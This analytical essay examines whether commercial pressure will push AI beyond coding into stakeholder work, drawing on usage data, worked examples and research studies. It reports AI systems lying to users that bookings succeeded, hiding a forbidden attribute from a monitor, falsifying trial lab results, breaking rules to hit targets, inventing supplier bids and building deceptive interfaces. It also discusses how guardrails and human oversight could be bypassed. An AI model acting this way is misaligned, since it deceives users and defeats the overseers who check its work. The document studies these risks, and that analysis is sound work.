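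In 2025, coding made up 36 percent of use on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and 44 percent on the API, which companies use to connect their own software to the model, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. By February 2026, coding was 35 percent of use on Claude.ai and was increasingly moving to the API, according to The Decoder. The share of non-coding use on the chat service therefore hardly changed. Over an earlier period that ended in 2025, management tasks fell from 5 to 3 percent of Claude's use, and business and financial tasks fell from 6 to 3 percent, according to Fortune (2025).

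Shares like these can mislead when people switch products. Suppose 36 of every 100 chats are about code, and 20 of those move to Claude Code. Coding falls to 16 chats out of 80, or 20 percent, and everything else rises from 64 to 80 percent, even though nobody has used AI for anything new. To tell whether a rising share of office work on the chat service supports premise 4, a reader would also need the total number of sessions on every product.

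The June edition of Anthropic's index of AI use adds a survey of about 9,700 users, whose answers the company linked to their sessions. Managers were 23 percent of the respondents, but management tasks were only 4 percent of sessions. Anthropic (2026) takes this to mean that managers use Claude for the other parts of their jobs. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned judgment and understanding the situation, and more experienced respondents also mentioned building trust and managing people. People who believe this probably won't hand those tasks to AI soon, even if they may be wrong about "never".

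For product managers, the evidence comes from job adverts. *How Generative AI Is Changing the Product Manager Role in 2026* (2026) looked at 15,286 listings and found that employers asked for generative AI skills in about one in six, up from almost none three years earlier. These employers still expect to hire a product manager.

### How much do people delegate?

The same index rates how far each conversation leaves decisions to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code scored higher than chat and Cowork for 26 of 31 types of output, by an average of 0.37 points. About two-thirds of that gap came from people handing over more of the same kind of task. For example, a blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single instruction in Claude Code. People who choose a coding agent to write a blog post are probably unusually keen to delegate, so the product may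 explain only part of the difference.

Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate more to it than Claude.ai users do. Anthropic found in 2025 that 77 percent of business use through the API was automation, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. But automation here means that Claude completes a task with little input from the user, whatever happens to the result afterwards. A program that sorts a clinic's emails for the receptionists and a program that answers patients directly could both count as automated, though only the second acts alone. Much of the automated use was also coding. The 77 percent figure therefore doesn't show that firms have delegated three-quarters of their stakeholder work or similar work.

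### Did the coding bottleneck push AI into the office?

The use of AI agents for customer contact or planning doesn't show that a shortage outside coding led companies to use them there. Language models can write code, write emails and answer questions, and companies started using them for all three at about the same time. For example, a hotel that has never employed a programmer may use AI to answer its guests.

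Some of the timing doesn't fit the bottleneck explanation. According to LinkUp, listings for customer service representatives fell from about 150,000 in early 2022 to around 100,000, then levelled off. The steepest drop came after ChatGPT launched that November. If coding agents had driven AI into customer service, the drop should have come after they spread in 2025. The early fall may not have much to do with AI either, since early 2022 was the peak of a hiring boom. LinkUp also describes a study by the economists Faezeh Khosravi and Elaine Liu, which found that firms more exposed to AI shifted their openings towards jobs that involve a lot of communication. Their data end in mid-2025, when few firms had much experience with coding agents.

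Cowork's history suggests a third way for AI to move beyond coding. Anthropic says it was surprised when people without technical training started using Claude Code to organise folders and write spreadsheet formulas, and it built Cowork so that they wouldn't need a programmer's interface. The coding tool spread because its abilities were useful for other work, not because faster coding had created a backlog that users needed to clear.

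A researcher could test for a push by following software teams before and after they adopt coding agents. Waits for requirements should lengthen first, then the team should start using AI to elicit or negotiate them, and the waits should then get shorter. Teams with the same access to general-purpose AI but no coding agents should change less. Firms that are keen on one AI tool are often keen on others, though, so the researcher would also need to look at a department that never waits for code, such as payroll. Here is how that might come out, with invented numbers:

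| Rise in the share of firms using AI, in percentage points | With coding agents | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements work | 25 | 13 | 12 |
| Payroll | 17 | 10 | 7 |

General enthusiasm for AI would then explain about 7 of the 12 points, and the coding bottleneck could explain at most the other 5. The push should also be weaker in teams that rebuild old software to do exactly what it did before, because they have few new requirements to settle.

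The customer-support firm's switch to automated code review comes closest to this sequence so far. The firm could switch quickly because it already owned the code and the tools. Before an agent could take over the interviews at the clinic, the receptionists would have to agree to talk to it.

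## Does working with stakeholders require AI to steer outcomes?

Suppose the receptionists do agree to talk to an AI agent. Premise 5 is that the agent can do stakeholder work well only by steering outcomes. This threatens confinement only if steering outcomes means steering people, and how much stakeholder work requires steering people depends on the activity.

### Interviewing, negotiating and judging

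When an AI agent asks a receptionist to go through her last five calls, it chooses the question for what it can learn from the answer, and she can go on working exactly as before. The software firm can therefore grade the interview on accuracy, by watching the front desk for a week and comparing what happens with the agent's report. If the receptionists follow 13 rules and the agent reported 10 of them, it scores 10 out of 13. The grade has to come from these observations because if the receptionists rate the interview themselves, an agent can do well by being pleasant and agreeing with them.

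Before a mediator proposes that the manager gets 80 percent of appointments online and the doctors control their diaries, it must predict whether both sides will accept. A program could do part of this by having each side score the options in private, then listing the deals that can't be improved for one side without hurting another. But the doctors may exaggerate how much they care about their diaries, or refuse to score anything until somebody has listened to their complaints. To get past that, the mediator has to change what people believe or will accept, which is steering people in the ordinary sense.

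What the mediator steers towards still matters. If the clinic grades it on whether everyone signs, it has an incentive to play down what the receptionists would lose under the deal. It has much less incentive to do so if the clinic asks each side a week later to explain the deal and say whether they still accept it.

After a release, an agent can measure whether a limit on open bookings cut missed appointments from 9 to 7 percent without steering outcomes, because its answer can be correct whether or not the clinic keeps the limit. If the agent also changes the site, measures again and makes another change, it is steering outcomes by definition, because it is reacting to how patients responded to its own earlier changes.

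So premise 5 is too broad. It holds for persuading people and running a live product, but mostly not for interviewing and measurement. A firm could give AI a good deal of stakeholder work, but not all of it, without having it steer anybody.

### Fewer abandoned bookings

Suppose the clinic counts a booking as abandoned if the patient leaves the form unfinished or cancels later, and tells an agent to reduce the number. The agent could rewrite a confusing question on the form. It could also remove the cancel button, so that patients have to phone. With invented numbers for one month:

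| | Now | Clearer form | Cancelling by phone only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who start the form | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Leave it unfinished | 200 | 150 | 200 |
| Cancel later | 80 | 85 | 35 |
| Abandoned bookings | 280 | 235 | 235 |

Both changes get the same score, but the second leaves 45 patients booked for appointments they would have cancelled. Those who don't turn up waste slots that the receptionists could have given to someone else. An agent that learns only from the score gets no extra reward for the clearer form, and removing a button is easier than finding out which question confuses people.

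Language models produce designs like this even without feedback from users. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) had four models write 1,080 components of online shops, such as shopping carts and sign-up forms. A third of the prompts included nine business rules, one of which was to minimise abandoned shopping carts. These rules raised the share of components with at least one deceptive design from 52.5 to 68.3 percent, while a set of rules about users' interests lowered it only to 46.7 percent. Eighty-two percent of the components for cancelling a membership were deceptive, and the most extreme let customers pause a membership but not end it.

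The researchers defined deception broadly, including bright red buttons meant to create urgency and sign-up forms with no privacy notice. They also told the models to imitate real shops, many of which use such tricks. In a second experiment, a prompt based on human values reduced the deception most.

These models only wrote code and had no contact with customers. So keeping an agent away from patients wouldn't stop the software it writes from steering those patients.

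### Training on results or on steps

What a job requires is separate from how a developer trains a model to do it. In outcome training, the model attempts the job many times, and the developer reinforces whatever led to good final results. In step training, often called process supervision, an overseer rates each step by whether it looks like a sensible way to proceed.

Outcome training can discover methods no overseer would have thought of, and nobody has to rate every step. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) argued for step training but expected outcome training to overtake it in performance unless somebody built better infrastructure. It also warned that feedback on outcomes may reward a model for deceiving its users.

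In mathematics, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that feedback on steps trained better judges of solutions than feedback on outcomes did. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that, under standard assumptions about the data, learning from outcomes isn't fundamentally much harder, because the extra data it needs grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. For stakeholder work, though, the main concern is which behaviour the training rewards.

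Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a version of step training for agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action at step i that maximises all the rewards from then on:

r_i + r_(i+1) + … + r_T

Their method maximises only

r_i + a_i

where a_i is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what happens. The agent can still follow a long plan, but training gives it no reason to set up a later reward in a way the overseer doesn't understand.

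In one experiment, an agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. By design, cash flow indicated the right decision 70 percent of the time and nationality always did. The agent with ordinary training learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for some applicants. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality detected nothing. The agent trained with the new method scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

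The method doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as flattering a client. The hidden signals also came back when approval depended on what actually happened next. And the agent can't learn strategies that are good for reasons no overseer understands, so Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems.

An agent trained on approved steps can still respond to results at work. When missed appointments rise, it can read the figures and propose a limit on open bookings, and an overseer can approve both steps before anyone knows whether the limit will help. The agent then steers outcomes in the sense of premise 5, even though it wasn't trained on whether its steering succeeded. It may do the job less well than an agent trained on outcomes. If reminders worked best at eleven on a Sunday night, that agent might discover this, but an overseer would probably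 reject the idea unless somebody had proposed a trial of unusual hours.

### What models learn from people's reactions

In an early experiment on outcome training, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, to earn thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the model was a booking assistant whose software returned an error, hidden from the user, whenever it tried to make a booking. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through.

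The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This could stop the lies, but the assistant instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination. In a therapy setting, only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly have shown the problem.

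Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad answers, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. They found that conversations of up to ten turns did not make the behaviour worse, but they suspect that unstable training explains this. The booking lie also earns a high rating only because patients rate the assistant before they arrive at the clinic. If they rated it afterwards, they would rate it poorly for inventing an appointment.

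A follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), found that the result depends heavily on the setting. The researchers trained 11 models in three of the four settings, leaving out the booking assistant. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm) but more when they gave general advice (0.81) or discussed politics (0.72). Telling the models in the advice setting that they were therapists removed the link between size and harm.

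In the two advice settings, the models could also raise their ratings harmlessly by asking the user questions. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the reward allowed harm but did not require it. Their largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for leading models.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition directly. They had two models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, 20 simulated people chose between two messages. The researchers trained the models on the winning messages and, in a variant called text feedback, also on the audience's reasons for its choices. Another model then checked for problems in messages about 1,024 new products, candidates and stories.

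| Messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after text feedback | Llama before | Llama after text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

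Results worsened in nine of the ten comparisons, though mostly by small amounts. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14 percent rise is Llama's change from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024. The checker examined the messages three times and twice found the same rate before and after training. The increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts is much harder to dismiss.

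El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of by short biographies. Misrepresentation and populism rose again on average, but election disinformation didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The simulated buyers also never received the product, so they couldn't return it or warn others.

The commercial gain carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. If two otherwise equal sellers split the market in that proportion, the one with the trained model would get 28 percent more customers than its rival. A firm that chooses another training method may have to give up sales.

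### Can an agent steer within a mandate?

Human professionals steer outcomes all the time without taking over the organisations they work for. The firm's analyst tries to get the doctors and receptionists to agree, but she doesn't lie to them or change the clinic's opening hours. If an AI agent can work within similar limits, premise 5 could be true without leading to much harm.

In short tests, some models keep to their mandate under pressure to reach a target. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave 12 models 40 scenarios in which a performance target conflicted with an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial when only 30 qualified, and Minimax-M2.7 altered the lab results of 25 others. Across the models, the rate of serious violations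 ranged from zero in 80 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20.

Those agents had their rules in the prompt. In an office, many rules are in documents, and the person who assigned the work is often away. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open models on 97 tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule. They also varied persistence by telling the agent to finish the job and sending it back up to six times if it stopped.

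| Where the agent finds the rule | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| An internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents had nearly always seen the rule before they broke it. With persistence, the violation rate for rules in documents ranged from 1.0 percent for GLM 5.3 to 89.7 percent for gpt-oss-120b. The test is deliberately harsh because the agents couldn't ask anyone for permission.

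Even a low violation rate adds up in a role that lasts for months. An agent that meets one such conflict a week and breaks the rule 1 percent of the time has a 23 percent chance of at least one violation in half a year. The clinic's mandate would also be spread over documents, habits and a list taped to the desk, so it is closer to the second row of the table than the first.

The longest tests are simulations, such as the one described on Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. Claude Opus 4.6 won partly by avoiding refunds and coordinating prices, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Claude Opus 5 later set a record average balance of $11,182, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it invented supplier bids, broke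 agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

Earlier agents in real businesses had almost the opposite fault. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that they regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and none made a meaningful profit. The simulated agents competed on their final balance, with nobody to intervene, and may have treated the year as a game. The analyst at the clinic, by contrast, expects to meet the same receptionists next month and would lose their trust if she cheated. An agent would probably keep to its mandate better if the clinic checked how it got its results as well as the results themselves.

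### Does a long role need a lasting goal?

Another reply to premise 5 is that an agent can plan without having a lasting goal. An agent plans within a task if it compares possible outcomes to decide what to do, and stops pursuing them when the task ends. It has a lasting goal if it keeps working towards an outcome afterwards, or resists when people try to change its aim. An agent that spends an afternoon looking for a deal between the manager and the doctors only needs to plan within the task.

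A job that lasts for months seems to need the second as well, but the clinic can keep the goal outside the agent. Suppose the manager writes "bring missed appointments down to 5 percent" in a document. Every Monday, a new run of the agent reads the document, last week's figures and notes from earlier runs, makes one change and stops. Together, the runs steer the rate of missed appointments for months, but none has to plan beyond its own Monday. If the manager changes the target to shorter phone queues, the next run works on that.

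The notes are a weak point because they could preserve an old goal even though nobody built an agent with a lasting one. If an earlier run wrote "keep cancelling by phone only, because it works", later runs may follow that advice long after the target has changed. The clinic could check for this by changing the target and comparing a run that can read the notes with one that can't.

Training also matters. If a developer rewards each Monday's run for the whole year's results, a run can earn more reward by setting things up for the next one, much as the loan agent set up its decision with its summary.

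So far, some agents in long roles have had trouble remembering their own rules. According to *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026), Luna, the AI shop manager that forgot its own staff policy, had been in the job for only about four months. Long roles require an agent to remember its commitments. If it promised the receptionists in March that they could keep holding slots back, the June run needs a record of that promise. But remembering a promise isn't the same as having a lasting goal, since a promise only limits what the agent may do.

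### Advice without action

A firm could also let the agent advise and leave every action to a person. This suits measuring a release's effects, which is part of judging it. For example, the agent reports how the booking limit affects missed appointments and phone calls, and the manager decides whether to keep the limit.

Limiting AI to advice works less well as a general answer, because advice also influences people. The models in El and Zou's experiment only wrote text, and the audience made every choice. The booking assistant talked people out of their trips in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that even their method leaves an agent with an incentive to make the overseer think well of its proposals. An adviser that learns from whether the manager says yes could learn to leave the extra phone calls out of its advice.

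Over several months, the manager will probably also check less. If the first 50 recommendations turn out well, she may approve the next 50 without reading the figures, and the agent is then effectively running the site.

The clinic could instead reward the adviser for accurate forecasts. If the adviser predicts that missed appointments will fall to 7 percent and they fall to 7.2, it scores well whether or not the manager likes the news. In a long role, however, the adviser could raise its score by recommending that the clinic not change the site, because changes that do very little are the easiest to forecast.

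## Could AI be kept to code despite the commercial pressure?

A clinic that takes advice from an AI system but carries out every change itself has put one limit on that system. Confinement to code combines four:

- Subject matter. The agent works on programs, specifications and tests, and on nothing else.
- Access. The agent can't contact people or change live systems.
- Objectives. The agent gets a task that ends, such as passing a set of tests, instead of a standing goal, such as fewer missed appointments.
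- Length of task. The agent stops after an hour or a day, and a person decides whether to start it again.

### Which limits does stakeholder work break?

| Work at the clinic | Subject matter | Access | Objectives | Length of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewing the receptionists | Breaks it | Breaks it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Mediating between the manager and the doctors | Breaks it | Breaks it | Strains it, because the agent has to change what people will accept | Keeps it |
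| Measuring the effects of a release | Breaks it | Keeps it, if somebody exports the figures | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Running the live site for months | Breaks it | Breaks it | Breaks it | Breaks it, unless a person restarts each run |

All four jobs break the limit on subject matter, but only running the site needs a standing goal. That difference matters because the limits probably aren't equally important for safety. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues name three "pillars" of agency: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and the pursuit of goals. They claim that an AI system needs all three to escape human control in the ways they fear, so removing any one would prevent most of these risks. If so, a firm could let an agent interview receptionists and still avoid most of these risks by giving it no standing goals. The agent could still leak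 patients' details or misreport what the receptionists said.

Programmers' demand for longer unsupervised runs puts pressure on one of these limits, even when AI is used only for coding. By February 2026, Claude Code's longest unsupervised runs lasted over 45 minutes, up from under 25 three months earlier, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls are to do with software engineering*.

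Today's leading models can already answer questions about medicine, employment law and office politics, and people use them for far more than code. A firm can limit only the role it gives such a model or the product it builds around it. For example, the clinic's software firm could keep its agent offline while another company used the same model to answer patients' questions.

A leading model that knows only about code has been proposed but not built. It might not program very well either, since it would have to understand an instruction to hold slots back for people who fall ill overnight. Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that developers can limit an AI system's task without limiting what it knows, and that broad knowledge improves work such as translation.

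### What it costs to keep people at the front desk

Once AI makes coding, review and testing ten times as fast, the clinic's 100-hour project takes 41.5 hours, 20 of which are requirements work. If AI made requirements work ten times as fast too, that work would take 2 hours and the whole project would take 23.5. A firm that keeps people doing the requirements work gives up a further speedup of about 1.8 times (41.5/23.5).

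The same 18 hours mattered less before AI. Cutting them from a 100-hour project would have made it only 1.22 times as fast. At $80 an hour, the rate implied by a $1,600 fee for 20 hours, the restriction costs the firm $1,440 a site both before and after, minus whatever the AI system costs. But the pressure grows as the firm's other costs shrink, because a rival without the restriction would have needed 18 percent less labour before and needs 43 percent less now.

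These figures include no time for checking the agent's interviews. If checking took 5 hours, the project would take 28.5 hours and the firm would give up only a 1.46-fold speedup. But some of the project's last 15 hours, such as those spent on the missed appointments, are also stakeholder work, so strictly confining AI to code would lose the firm more time than the example shows.

The firm could also let AI do only some of the requirements work. Suppose AI can halve the requirements hours by drafting questions, summarising transcripts and building prototypes, while people hold every conversation. Suppose also that the decisions, such as settling on 60 percent, take only 1 of the 20 hours.

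| What people keep | Requirements hours | Project hours | Further speedup given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requirements work | 20 | 41.5 | 1.77 |
| Every conversation, with AI helping behind the scenes | 10 | 31.5 | 1.34 |
| The decisions only | 2.9 | 24.4 | 1.04 |
| Nothing | 2 | 23.5 | 1 |

Keeping people in charge of the decisions would make the project about 4 percent slower than handing everything to AI. A firm might accept that delay indefinitely, even if it couldn't afford to keep people doing all the requirements work.

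Having people handle the contact with stakeholders costs more, and it limits the agent less than it seems to. If an analyst reads the agent's questions aloud and types in the answers, the agent is conducting the interview through her. Bengio and colleagues likewise point out that an AI system in a sandbox, a closed computer environment, can still affect the world through the people who operate it.

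### Why tools might give way to agents

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies Amdahl's law to the people who supervise machines. If a person accounts for half the time a trading program takes to reach each decision, the program can never run more than twice as fast while that person stays involved. As the machine improves, removing the person brings a larger gain. Eventually a firm may prefer an AI system that is worse in many ways but faster or cheaper.

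Branwen's best example is "advanced chess", in which people compete with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players let the computer suggest moves and picked among them. By around 2007, human mistakes, even a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games. People now mostly prepare openings. The human role shrank without anyone having to change the rules, because players who interfered with the computer lost.

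Branwen also argues that acting makes an AI system more intelligent, because an agent can choose what to study, how long to think about it and which experiment to run next. For example, the Go program AlphaGo first reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself. By this reasoning, an agent that can phone the receptionists will ask about whatever it is least sure of, while an agent that only gets a transcript is limited to the questions somebody else asked. Keeping the agent to code would then make the firm's work less accurate as well as slower.

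But most of Branwen's examples are actions inside a computer, such as selecting training data, searching a database or adjusting a model's design. A coding agent in a sandbox could do much of this without dealing with people. His argument about intelligence is therefore a good reason to expect agents to outperform tools, but a weaker one to expect AI to move beyond programming.

Competition adds to the pressure even when nobody likes the result. Suppose two software firms each earn $100,000 a year while both keep people at the front desk. If one switches to AI agents, it earns $130,000 and the other earns $60,000. If both switch, they cut their prices and earn $90,000 each. Each firm does better by switching whatever the other does, though both end up poorer than before. Bengio and colleagues describe a race of this kind among AI developers and conclude that only global coordination can stop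 it. The software firms' case differs because the clinics gain from the lower prices, so a regulator would have reason to prevent the switch only if someone showed that it does harm.

### One permission at a time

A firm might stop limiting its AI to code without deciding to, by giving its coding agent one more kind of access whenever the lack of it became a nuisance. The hours here are invented, but they add up to the 18 hours that AI could save on requirements.

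| The agent gains access to | Reason | Hours saved | Project hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's support tickets | Somebody has to rewrite each one as a specification | 3 | 38.5 |
| Logs from the live site | The tickets don't show what patients clicked | 3 | 35.5 |
| Transcripts of meetings | The specifications leave things out | 5 | 30.5 |
| The receptionists' phone number | The analyst only passes questions along | 7 | 23.5 |

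The tickets make the project 8 percent faster, and the phone number makes it 30 percent faster. If the firm had begun with the phone number, the gain from it would have been only 20 percent. Each permission shortens the project, so the next one saves a larger share of what remains. The next permission also looks like a smaller step, because an agent that has read every meeting transcript already knows most of what the receptionists would say. The firm could resist this pressure by deciding in advance which permission it will never grant, instead of judging each request separately.

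People who use coding agents have already loosened a related limit, the need to approve each of the agent's actions. New users let Claude Code act without asking throughout about 20 percent of sessions, and more experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Some of the experienced users may have been more trusting from the start. They still supervise the agent, and Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they interrupt it more often when something looks wrong, though The Decoder describes that increase as small. Anthropic also says that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them, so users don't hand over everything as soon as the models can handle it.

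The customer-support firm that doubled its output did something similar when it let more pull requests through without human review. In both cases, the people who found the check inconvenient, or their managers, could relax it themselves. A clinic's contract that bars the software firm from connecting an agent to patient records should last longer, because a programmer in a hurry can't waive it.

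Keeping AI to code can also fail without commercial pressure. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes agents that acted on outside systems in ways nobody had requested, though the real-world impact was minimal.

### Limiting goals instead of topics

Drexler offers one of the most developed arguments that people can keep control of very capable AI, but he doesn't propose confining it to code. He describes how AI could divide engineering design into separate tasks. One system talks with the client and drafts a rough concept. Another turns the concept into a technical specification. Others generate, simulate and score designs, and people compare the results. Drexler includes "effective elicitation of human intentions" among the things AI should help with. He considers human oversight "a source of value" because the purpose of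 a design is to give people what they want.

At the clinic, one agent could interview the receptionists, write down their rules and stop. Another could produce four versions of the site, and a third could estimate how each would affect missed appointments. The manager would then choose a version. Together these agents would do most of the stakeholder work, but none would have an ongoing goal of changing how the clinic runs.

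Competition might not destroy this arrangement. Drexler thinks it pushes people out of some decisions much more than others. In missile defence or high-speed trading, a person who takes a second to respond loses. Strategic decisions leave more time, and mistakes in them do more harm. An AI system that could make an excellent decision could also suggest several excellent options, so a person who chooses among them gives up little. Drexler therefore expects senior people to keep their authority. This fits the 4 percent cost of keeping people only for the decisions. But his argument gives the firm no reason to keep an analyst for the other 19 hours, so it doesn't support confining AI to code.

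The manager's authority is worth less if the agents manipulate her. Drexler proposes training an adviser on how good its advice would be if the client followed it, whether or not the client does. Suppose an adviser could recommend either of these:

- a limit on open bookings, with its drawbacks stated plainly, which is worth 10 points to the clinic and which the manager accepts half the time
- a new set of reminders, with a slick sales pitch, which is worth 7 points and which she accepts nine times in ten

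An adviser trained on results expects 5 points from the limit and 6.3 from the reminders, so it learns to pitch the reminders. An adviser trained by Drexler's method compares the points each would earn if the manager accepted it, 10 for the limit and 7 for the reminders, and recommends the limit. The method is hard to apply because the clinic sees results only from advice that the manager accepts. If the developer scores rejected advice as zero, the adviser goes back to comparing 5 with 6.3.

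Drexler concedes that when developers compete for users, the most appealing advice will often be harmful. A developer might leave every decision to the manager and still sell her an AI adviser that is very good at getting her to agree.

In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler keeps the same division of labour, in which AI systems propose plans, people choose among them, and specialised systems carry out tasks with fixed budgets. But he also expects AI to get around many bottlenecks by "bypassing inflexible organizations entirely". Customers could bypass a software firm that insisted on sending an analyst to every clinic.

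Drexler's proposal depends on developers being able to build highly capable systems that don't acquire goals of their own. He thinks lasting goals come from choices about design and tasks. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues instead that AIs become more driven and agent-like as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not the engineers want this. If the supplement is right, dividing the work among several agents would protect the clinic less than Drexler expects.

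### An AI system that only answers questions

Bengio and colleagues propose removing goals more completely, with a "Scientist AI" that has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. The clinic could ask how likely it is that missed appointments will stay above 7 percent if patients are limited to one open booking. The system might answer 0.3, but it would have no preference about the outcome and would take no action.

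Such a system would know a lot about clinics and patients, so it wouldn't be confined to code either. It could also check the work of ordinary agents. If an agent proposed removing the cancel button, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the software would block the change if the estimate exceeded a limit people had set. Bengio and colleagues say such a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks.

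Bengio and colleagues also describe how easily somebody could undo the Scientist AI design. A programmer could write a short loop that queries the system about what an agent would do to reduce missed appointments, acts on the answer, feeds back the new figures and repeats. The combination would pursue a goal even though the Scientist AI inside it had none. A firm under pressure to automate would have a good reason to write that loop. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures alone can't prevent this and also call for laws, regulation and treaties.

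### Who pays when something goes wrong?

Liability can make it cheaper to keep AI to code. Suppose that letting an agent deal with patients saves the firm $1,440 a site but adds one percentage point to the chance of a $200,000 claim. The extra risk costs $2,000 on average, which is more than the saving, so the firm keeps its analyst. If better agents halve the extra risk, it costs $1,000, and the firm switches. If an agent made fewer mistakes than the analyst, liability would be a reason to use AI.

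Liability also does less to deter firms with few assets. A company with $50,000 and no insurance can't pay a $200,000 claim, so the same extra percentage point of risk costs it only $500 on average. Clinics could correct this by hiring only insured firms, whose insurers would then have a reason to ask what the agents are allowed to do.

A legal requirement for human approval is a stronger restraint because it applies even when the agent does the work well. It also removes the advantage of switching to AI first. With an expected penalty of more than $30,000 a year, each of the two competing software firms would be better off keeping people in requirements and stakeholder work, whatever the other did.

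Branwen's own cases suggest that such rules can last. He says human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents, and he isn't sure that pilots make flights safer on balance. Yet airliners still carry two pilots because regulators require it, so no airline can undercut the others by leaving them out. By contrast, the US Air Force struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its drones, and Branwen saw signs that those pilots were becoming rubber stamps. By 2019, Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people would only audit afterwards. The Pentagon had promised to keep a person in control, but unlike an airline bound by aviation law, it could change the rule itself.

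Drexler points out that in medicine, laws, regulations and institutional rules usually require human oversight of experiments on living subjects and of clinical treatment. In his view, this makes oversight part of the task.

These cases show that people can stay in a process for decades at considerable cost, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone can keep machines out of one. An airliner has two pilots and an autopilot. A rule that a doctor must approve every letter to a patient would still allow AI to write all the letters. If there were 300 a day and she spent two minutes on each, she would need ten hours, so she would soon read some less carefully. To protect patients, the rule would also have to limit how many letters one doctor may approve in a day.

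### Does "nobody" follow?

Commercial pressure may well lead many firms to stop confining AI to code without making confinement impossible for the rest. The bottleneck argument's conclusion that nobody can confine AI to code applies to every firm, product and law, so a single hospital that kept its coding agents on a closed network for ten years would disprove it. Even Branwen, who thinks the pressure will always be there, allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs".

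If the danger comes from whichever developer first lets AI work beyond code, confining AI for safety requires every developer to keep the limit. Suppose each has a 95 percent chance of keeping it for a year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep it is 77 percent with five developers but only 8 percent with fifty. Models that anyone can download greatly increase the number of people who have to cooperate. In practice, the choices wouldn't be independent. One firm's success with unconfined agents could tempt all the others at once, and an enforced law could restrain nearly all of them.
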